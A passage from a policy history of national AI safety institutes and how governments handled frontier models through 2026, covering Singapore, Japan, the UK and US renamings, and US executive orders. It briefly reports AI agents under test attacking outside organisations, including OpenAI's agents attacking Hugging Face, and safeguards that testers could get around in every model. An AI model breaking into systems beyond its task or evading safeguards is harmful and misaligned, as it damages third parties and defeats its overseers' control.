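The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for models used only for research and development before they go on the market (recital quoted in gdpr.blog.hu, 2024). This exemption makes more sense for ordinary products. A prototype toaster in a laboratory endangers few people, so product regulators can usually wait until it is on sale. But the AI agents attacked outside organisations while their developers were still testing them, and lawyers quoted in the press argued that the exemption put such tests outside the Commission's authority.

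Bloomberg's sources described a possible answer, which is to treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because its duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for a model already on sale when the company tested it. No court had decided the question by early December.

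Whatever the outcome, the EU case supports the looser version of the transfer claim better than the British or American case does. Laws on everyday harms gave the EU the power to demand answers, impose fines and take a product off the market, and a tested procedure for using that power against large technology companies. They did not provide enough people who could test a frontier model, and the Commission recruited its early specialists from universities, AI companies and UK AISI.

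The office also had little chance to practise on everyday AI cases under the same Act. In 2026 legislators postponed most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, but kept the August date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

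## 2024–2026: Other countries create or redesignate institutes

Most governments that followed the UK and the US gave the work to organisations they already had. Singapore chose a university research centre, Japan an agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea an electronics research institute. Several started with fairness, privacy or local languages rather than weapons. Singapore and Japan then moved towards more severe risks in 2026, so they fit the sequence in the transfer claim more closely than the UK or the US do.

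### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

Singapore's institute began as the Digital Trust Centre, a research programme on privacy and data. Josephine Teo, the communications minister, launched the centre on 1 June 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. The National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that leads Singapore's digital development, gave it S$50 million, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). Nanyang Technological University hosts it. Its job was to support research, help companies turn the results into products, provide a protected environment for experiments in data sharing, and train 100 researchers.

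Its subject was "trust technologies", which IMDA's *Trust Tech* describes as tools that help guarantee privacy and give people confidence in digital transactions. Some of these tools let two companies analyse their combined customer data without either seeing the other's records. AI was a smaller part of the programme. One of the Digital Trust Centre's four listed research areas, "trusted accreditation", includes ways to test whether an AI system is fair.

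IMDA designated Singapore's Digital Trust Centre as the national AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). A day earlier, leaders at the second AI summit, in Seoul, had backed an international network of such institutes, which may explain the timing.

After the designation, the centre kept its host, its 2022 grant and its original tasks, and it still aims to help industry go digital. It added four areas of interest: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, the reliability of content, and governance.

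Singapore's institute has concentrated on two kinds of testing. The first, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, checks whether models work safely and fairly in different languages and cultures, since some failures appear only outside English. The institute worked with Japan's to translate local safety benchmarks, and with Canada's to study whether a language model that grades other models' answers is consistent across languages. The second covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Singapore and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak data during routine work.

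The institute also studies emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of letting it think for them. Most of these subjects are everyday harms. The institute does not list weapons as a subject, but its research on how agents behave has some bearing on loss of control.

In May 2024 IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, released Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for companies that build applications on language models. The Straits Times' *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* reported that it could check whether an application understood local culture and whether an attacker could make it produce violent content. One component looked for toxic terms in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. The institute later used Moonshot in joint international tests of agents, which are more autonomous than the ordinary products it first tested. This is a modest example of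 reuse, because a toolkit can run the tests and record the answers, but people still have to decide which dangerous skills to test for.

IMDA is closer to a harm regulator than any other host outside the EU. It regulates telecommunications and media, partly to protect consumers, and has a role in data protection through the Personal Data Protection Commission. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* calls it a regulating agency. IMDA is also responsible for the institute overall, including its policy and foreign partnerships, while the Digital Trust Centre leads the technical work.

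But IMDA also promotes the digital industry, and its AI testing seems to belong mainly to that side of the agency. The official who explained Moonshot to The Straits Times worked in IMDA's "biztech group", and companies used the toolkit by choice. Teo said at the time that Singapore had no immediate plans for a general AI law, because existing laws on personal data and online falsehoods already dealt with some of the harms. The institute therefore sits under an agency that is only partly a regulator, but its money, staff and methods came from a research programme.

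Singapore turned towards frontier models in 2026. In April Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws. On 12 June IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore access to frontier models for safety and security tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, was not a leading developer of such models, but Microsoft's cloud service offers models from other companies.

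On 2 October Teo called the companies' safeguards "important, but insufficient", partly because malicious users can turn to models that anyone can download. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* also reported her saying that the institute was building the country's capability to evaluate advanced systems, so it was evidently still acquiring that capability more than two years after its designation.

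Anthropic agreed later that month to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's digital ministry on evaluating its models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* quoted Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, praising the country's "long track record of investment in model testing and evaluation". If he meant it, Singapore's earlier work on ordinary AI products had helped persuade a frontier developer to work with it. However, Mann had other good reasons to praise Singapore, since he was speaking at the opening of Anthropic's office there and the country's sovereign wealth fund is one of the company's major investors.

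On the same day, IMDA released a starter kit for companies that want to test agents. It helps them check which tools an agent used, what data it read and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted the safety institute, among other bodies, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

### Japan's institute for guidelines and standards

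Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. It opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which belongs to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists the institute's provisional responsibilities as studying standards and methods for evaluating AI safety and working with foreign institutes such as the British and American ones.

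Ten ministries and agencies founded Japan's institute with five research and technology organisations. The defence ministry, the police and the national security secretariat took part, but no consumer-protection or data-protection authority did. Five teams within an existing IPA centre took on the daily work, and the centre's head became the institute's secretary general, according to Japan AISI's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). The institute described itself as "not an R&D organization"; it would survey research, compare standards and write guidance.

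Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) defines AI safety broadly, as fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The risks it covers include psychological and economic harm as well as physical harm. The institute noted that the United States had expanded the subject further to include national security.

The Japanese institute's first major task was to compare Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so that people using one could find the matching ideas in the other. Officials began the comparison in January 2024, before the institute existed, and the institute published the results in April and September. It also translated the NIST framework into Japanese. It then used the comparison when it prepared two guides, one on what to examine in a safety evaluation and the other on red-teaming. NIST's framework had now shaped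 a second country's institute, but again it did not provide tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Japanese government gave the institute a harder task in 2026, also after the release of Mythos. Under a draft plan from June, the institute would evaluate models' cyber capabilities and work with developers and foreign governments to gain access to the newest models. Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reported that officials would use the results to press makers of IT products to fix their software faster. On 14 July, the cabinet adopted the revised policy, which called for Japan to "significantly strengthen" the institute, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*.

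When a graver risk appeared, Japan turned to an existing institute that had spent two years on general AI safety. The institute already had foreign partners, ties to ten ministries and a guide to red-teaming. This partly supports the idea that governments learn by dealing with AI. But ministers thought the institute needed to become much stronger before it could do the new work, so its capacity was at best a starting point.

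### South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia

South Korea hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and opened its institute that November. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory under the science ministry. The ministry gave it a mandate that covers technical failures, misuse and loss of control, so it was meant to address severe risks from the start. In October 2026, at the first joint workshop with Japan's institute, its staff presented their model evaluations and their red-teaming of systems that handle both images and text. About 30 people attended, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

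Canada announced C$50 million for an institute in April 2024 and opened it in November, within the federal department for innovation and industry. The institute was set up to study risks from advanced AI, including threats to cybersecurity. Much of its research goes through two older organisations: the National Research Council, the government's main research agency, and CIFAR, which funds international research groups. The UK also placed its institute within a ministry, but Canada relied more on existing research bodies.

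In 2024 Araujo and colleagues described a French AI Evaluation Center and noted that the French government gave more weight to innovation than the British and American governments did. In January 2025 France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, known as INESIA. It is not a separate legal body but brings together four existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and PEReN, a team of data scientists that helps the state regulate digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer it jointly.

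Specialists at PEReN, a French technical service, had been examining the algorithms of large platforms on behalf of regulators. France then made them part of its safety institute. This is a small example of technical staff bringing experience from platform regulation to AI safety, but not of a harm regulator becoming a frontier-risk body, since PEReN has no power to impose fines.

According to Araujo and colleagues, debate in India before the government decided to create an institute centred on AI in health, education and agriculture, though participants also accepted that safety mattered. The electronics and IT ministry announced the institute in January 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme to develop the country's AI industry. The institute links universities and other research partners rather than working from a single laboratory. The ministry wanted tools and research suited to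 India's languages and social conditions, a focus that puts inclusion and useful applications ahead of catastrophic risks.

Australia was late to announce its institute, doing so in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding. The institute was to be part of the industry department and start work in early 2026. Crypto News Navigator links it to the government's December 2025 National AI Plan. The institute's first tasks were to monitor and test new AI systems and to advise ministers and existing regulators on gaps in the law.

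These five governments all placed their institutes in laboratories, research programmes or industry ministries rather than in harm regulators, probably because the chosen hosts already employed technical staff or had links to people who could do the work. The choice also suited governments that wanted to build an AI industry and did not want the institute to look like a new source of rules.

### The "first wave" grouping

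Araujo and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave". In October 2024 they defined the group as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. All three institutes did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other organisations, and evaluations were central to each function. The EU's AI Office was set up at the same time but did not meet the definition because it enforces a law. Singapore and Canada were possible members of the first wave, and France looked like the possible start of a second wave with more emphasis on innovation.

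These criteria describe how an institute works and give little information about where it came from. A unit in a ministry, an institute in a standards laboratory and a secretariat in an IT agency all qualified. Japan is also an awkward fit because, although it met the first and third criteria, its own documents covered fairness, privacy and transparency in AI generally rather than in advanced models.

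Parts of the account quickly became outdated. South Korea, India and Australia have since added institutes. It predicted that Japan would rely mainly on evaluations by other countries, but the Japanese government now wants its institute to evaluate the newest models itself. The prediction of a second wave has held up better, since India and France both combined safety with innovation.

The paper left out a Chinese AI safety network because it had weak links to government and had published little about its work. It instead cited TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee that had published guidance on testing generative AI output for problems such as ethnic discrimination, leaked trade secrets and calls to overthrow the socialist system. The guidance also directs companies to watch for long-term risks, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons,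 but requires no specific measures against them. Adding catastrophic risks to a standard about everyday ones was easy, but it did not give anyone a way to test for them.

### The international network

Ten countries and the EU backed the idea of a network of institutes in Seoul in May 2024. The network first met in San Francisco that November, and its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya had joined since Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul declaration but were not members. Membership did not require a working institute, since Australia took part a year before announcing one.

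At their first meeting, in San Francisco, the network's members worked on risks from AI-generated content, joint tests of models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The network therefore dealt with everyday and severe risks together from the start. Japan AISI reported that Japan and Singapore led the session on testing in several languages. Smaller institutes could contribute language expertise that the British and American ones lacked, because a team in London cannot easily judge whether a model's answer in Japanese is offensive or dangerous.

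In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title and making methods of measurement the stated common interest. The work seems to have changed less. Joint testing was one of the three original subjects, and Singapore AISI describes continued joint tests of agents under the new name. A focus on measurement helps members cooperate when they disagree about which risks matter most, since a good method for testing an agent is useful to all of them.

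### Origins compared

The table compares the ten bodies by the criteria for an institution's origin, with regulatory power added.

| Body | Parent | Stated purpose at founding | Source of first staff | Regulatory power | Type of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Science and technology ministry | Avoid surprise from advances in AI | Universities, AI companies, non-profits and the civil service | None | New unit in a ministry |
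| US | NIST, a standards laboratory | Evaluate models and write guidelines | NIST, the White House, universities and a non-profit | None | New institute in a standards agency |
| EU | The Commission's digital policy department | Enforce the AI Act, assess large models and promote AI | The department's own officials, then outside specialists | Yes | New office built on product-safety and platform law |
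| Singapore | IMDA, with a university as host | Trust technologies in 2022; AI safety science from 2024 | University researchers | None of its own | Existing research centre with a new role |
| Japan | IPA, an IT promotion agency | Study standards and methods for safety evaluation | IPA | None | New secretariat in an existing agency |
| South Korea | State electronics research institute | Study technical failures, misuse and loss of control | Research institute and universities | None | New unit in a laboratory |
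| Canada | Innovation and industry department | Study risks from advanced AI | Department officials and existing research bodies | None | New institute in a ministry |
| France | Defence and security secretariat and economy ministry | Evaluate AI and study its security | The four member organisations | None of its own | Network of existing bodies |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry | Safe AI suited to Indian conditions | Universities and research partners | None | Network within an industrial programme |
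| Australia | Industry department | Test AI systems and advise government | Unclear | None | New unit in a ministry |

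## 2025: Both institutes are renamed and turned towards security

The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The UK government announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February, and the US Commerce Department announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. Both institutes' original mandates covered everyday harms such as bias as well as severe risks. Neither government included bias in its institute's new tasks, but the UK kept crime and fraud.

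### The British announcement

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

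A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government also promised closer work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

The press release doesn't mention loss of control, but in his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He repeated the concern ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He had also told the institute to test models wherever they came from, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

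The table compares the institute's four evaluation areas from 2023 with Kyle's announcements and with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming.

| Evaluation area in 2023 | Kyle's announcements, February 2025 | Research agenda after the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, including cybercrime, biology, chemistry, weapons and disinformation | Weapons and cyberattacks remain, fraud and child sexual abuse are named, and disinformation does not appear | Cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse |
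| Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias and discrimination | Bias and discrimination are outside the institute's focus, and the other subjects do not appear | Human influence and societal resilience, with no separate area for bias or privacy |
| System safety and security | Kyle reported that testers could get around the safeguards of every model tested | Safeguard analysis |
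| Loss of control | Absent from the press release but prominent in Kyle's speech and letter | Autonomous systems |

Three of the four areas stayed largely intact. The government removed bias and discrimination from the fourth, societal impacts, and the institute kept much of the rest under new headings.

### Bias tests before the renaming

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The institute had always focused on weapons and cyberattacks, but it had also tested models for bias.

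The AI Safety Institute (2024) described one of these tests in February 2024. Its researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. They asked a language model to act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose career advice because biased answers could plausibly affect what a person later earned.

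They also repeated an academic study of image generators, using newer models. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. Some requests for a picture of "a poor white person" still produced people with mostly non-white faces.

The published record suggests that the institute began to move away from work on bias in 2024, about a year before it was renamed. Its testing plans from that February defined societal impacts as the effects on people of interacting with AI and the kinds of tasks they used it for, without listing discrimination or privacy. It planned to build on the bias work by measuring psychological effects and effects on what people believe. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its tests of publicly available models that April covered cyber skills, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias. The institute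 kept details of its methods confidential, so it may have continued some bias work without publishing it.

### Everyday harms that stayed

The institute continued to study several harms that people already suffer. The new team's early tests of criminal misuse measured whether models would help with ordinary crime. With government partners, researchers collected requests for technical help, such as how to embezzle money without being caught by auditors. They put each request to a range of models, repeating and rewording it, and used another model to grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. These tests used single text questions and measured only compliance. A model's answer may be no more useful to a criminal than a web search, so the institute planned further studies comparing the two.

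The societal resilience team, which the institute described as new for 2025, is further from national security. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's priorities as overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. The team planned to gather evidence on how people and businesses use AI, partly through interviews and field observations. The human influence team planned to study whether taking a model's advice on health, relationships or careers helps or harms people. The institute therefore still planned to study career advice, but its stated question was now about the user's wellbeing rather than unequal treatment.

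The AI Security Institute continued this work in 2026. In February it published a framework for evaluating misuse in fraud and cybercrime, and in April a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Kyle's speech suggests why the government treated bias differently from fraud and emotional dependence, which both stayed in the institute's remit. He said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He regarded these as political judgements, although the career-advice test had measured a difference in treatment without needing to settle what was fair. A division between present and future harms alone would not explain the decision, because fraud and emotional dependence are also present harms. Nor would a focus on crime, because a lonely user can become dependent on a chatbot without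 anyone committing a crime.

### Staff cuts and the creation of CAISI

The American institute nearly lost most of its staff before it was renamed. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. Its staff were not invited to the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including all its probationary employees. Axios explained that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new, so it was unclear whether the administration objected to their work or found them easy to fire. Fortune called the institute "effectively done for". The cuts in early March were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that subsidise the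 semiconductor industry, and that none were technical staff.

That spring, NIST gave the institute's research partners new instructions, which Wired reported and Smith (2025) described in Tech Policy Press. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". Under the previous agreement, NIST had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in models' answers.

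The new name followed on 3 June. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had no regulatory powers, so this described it poorly. Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House, also wanted to drop "safety" from the name. He had said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to call the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

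The US Department of Commerce kept CAISI inside NIST and made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Its tasks were broader than the new name suggests:

- It would develop guidelines for securing AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards.
- It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
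- It would compare the abilities of American and adversary AI systems and follow the use of foreign systems.
- It would look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI.
- It would work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluations.
- It would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

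Much of this continued the institute's earlier model tests, voluntary agreements and work with security agencies. Its founding tasks had not included studying foreign competitors or opposing other countries' regulations. The list omitted the guidance on privacy and discrimination that the White House had wanted from the institute in 2023, and it did not explicitly mention loss of control.

### The AI Action Plan

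In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI further duties. The centre was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It would also examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions or censored their answers.

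The administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. CAISI gained a clearer role in testing for severe risks, while the administration narrowed the document that had connected the center to everyday ones.

According to a NIST presentation (2026), CAISI's focus areas by March 2026 included the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and the protection of American AI from adversaries, but they did not include fraud or discrimination.

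### The consortium loses "safety" from its name

The institute's consortium of more than 280 outside organisations kept its original name for almost another year. NIST (2026) renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in a Federal Register notice on 29 May 2026, citing the Action Plan as part of its mandate.

NIST reused much of the consortium's founding text but changed its stated aim. Its 2023 *Federal Register Notice* describes a new measurement science to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The 2026 version shortens this to "the development and use of AI".

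The task groups are less one-sided than the new wording. NIST planned six, including one on assessing the risks and effects of AI, and restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another group has "bias effects" in its name, but its work is very different from checking whether hiring software discriminates. It covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, and aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, "much of the Consortium's previous work will continue", and activities are expected to resume "in earnest" in August 2026.

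### The argument over narrower mandates

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. Smith called the removal of fairness from the research agreements short-sighted. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, described the British renaming as a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting security threats and crime.

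These critics had reason to worry about lost connections. In 2023 the UK government planned for its institute's tests of societal impacts to build on outside research into responsible AI, and there was less reason for such cooperation once bias was off the agenda. Some methods could also have been useful for both kinds of risk. The career-advice researchers changed one fact about a user and counted how the answers changed. A tester could use the same design to check whether a model gives more help with a dangerous experiment to someone who claims to be a scientist. But nobody has shown that the institutes lost a specific method this way, and the British institute kept social scientists and studies of human users.

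The British government argued for dividing the work. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. The institute could then concentrate on "the most serious risks". Specialist staff were scarce, and a team that understands weapons has no particular advantage in judging a recruitment tool. But neither programme was a substitute for the institute's own tests of leading models for bias.

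MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change to the American institute as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is a fair description of the tests for biological and cyber risks, but it fits the work on discrimination less well because the administration removed that work from the mandate.

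### What the renamings change about origin

CAISI remained in NIST, and the British institute was still in the science and technology ministry when Kyle renamed it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Like the institute's first home, the Cabinet Office is not a harm regulator.

The founding documents of both institutes covered a mixture of everyday and severe risks, though the new mandates can make it look as if governments had created them only for national security. That mixture offered a chance to see, inside a single organisation, whether experience with bias or privacy helped staff test for weapons risks. Both governments largely gave up that chance within two years. Britain kept a smaller chance to study carry-over through its work on fraud and emotional dependence, though there the staff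 were applying methods from frontier testing to everyday harms.

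## 2026: Which public bodies handled the most capable models

In 2026 governments had to deal with AI models that could find serious software flaws on a large scale, and with AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. In the United States, CAISI tested the models, but senior officials and security agencies made most of the decisions about them. A consumer regulator and federal prosecutors took on larger roles after the break-ins.

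### New agreements and a short-lived director

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April, and the White House forced him out after four days. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

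After Chris Fall took over, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. These let it test the companies' models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Five large American developers were now voluntarily giving it access to their models.

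Another agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos model and was testing it, according to American media reports cited in Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). The notice of the new agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website before the end of May. The Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order. CAISI continued to test models, so the agreements seem to have remained in place.

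### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It was published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, and most of it concerns the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3 sets up a voluntary procedure for frontier models:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold.
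2. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

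The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to design this procedure in consultation with NIST. NIST is not among the bodies that the NSA director must consult when designating a model, and the order does not mention CAISI. In 2024 the NSA had joined the TRAINS taskforce, which the US institute chaired. Under the new order the NSA had the leading role, and NIST, the institute's parent agency, was one of several advisers.

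A national security memorandum followed on 5 June. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed the heads of the defence and energy departments, the intelligence community and the NSA to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI, help that could include joint testing. The Wall Street Journal noted that the memorandum's section on AI threats also leaves out CAISI.

There was a reasonable case for giving the NSA this work, because its staff already had security clearances and knew about unpublished software flaws and foreign hackers' methods. But Trump's order covers much less than Biden's 2023 order. Its tests measure only cyber skills, whereas Biden's definition of a dangerous model also included helping with biological and chemical weapons and evading human control.

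Critics objected to the secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, although their reviews would add time. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also asked who would be told the evaluation results.

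The Congressional Research Service warned that a developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also depended on money that agencies already had. CBS News reported that the White House had finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

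On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also dates the halt to June. The August date in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, is when Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

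Officials disagreed about the change. Some thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI spoke to the administration about preserving CAISI's powers.

The halt took away one of the main advantages of putting CAISI inside NIST, which was that a civilian body could share its findings with researchers and the public. Some secrecy was justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into systems could help an attacker. But the joint British and American reports of 2024 had given test scores and compared models without explaining how to carry out an attack. Once CAISI stopped publishing anything similar, outsiders could no longer use its results to check a company's own.

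### Export controls on Anthropic

Later in June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, which led to the company's Mythos and Fable models going offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other developers. The executive order had stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing, but Lutnick was using a separate power over exports.

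CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials. But Transformer concluded that their evaluations had little effect on the decision, which it attributed to a struggle for influence among Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

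Bessent had no direct responsibility for AI testing, but Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to him. He had earlier worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. He and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, who may have exaggerated their own side's part, but in all of them political officials made the decision. CAISI had technical staff and access to the models. Lutnick had a legal power that could take the models off the market, and nobody had to follow CAISI's advice when using that power.

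### CAISSI and the White House

On 29 September Trump signed another order, telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). By mid-October press reports were calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

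The White House was also taking more control of the centre's work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report from 12 October, relayed a story in The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A senior Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

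On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This differs from a transfer of three people, but it suggests a similar shift. The centre was still part of the Commerce Department. Fall had resigned as director after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, though they did not describe a case of this happening. Others thought that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected more broadly that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

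Testing methods were a problem, along with secrecy and weak leadership. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, said there was still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step it took.

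### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer and confirmed it publicly on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a source who said the agency had taken the first steps before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack therefore did not start the inquiry, although it made the subject more urgent.

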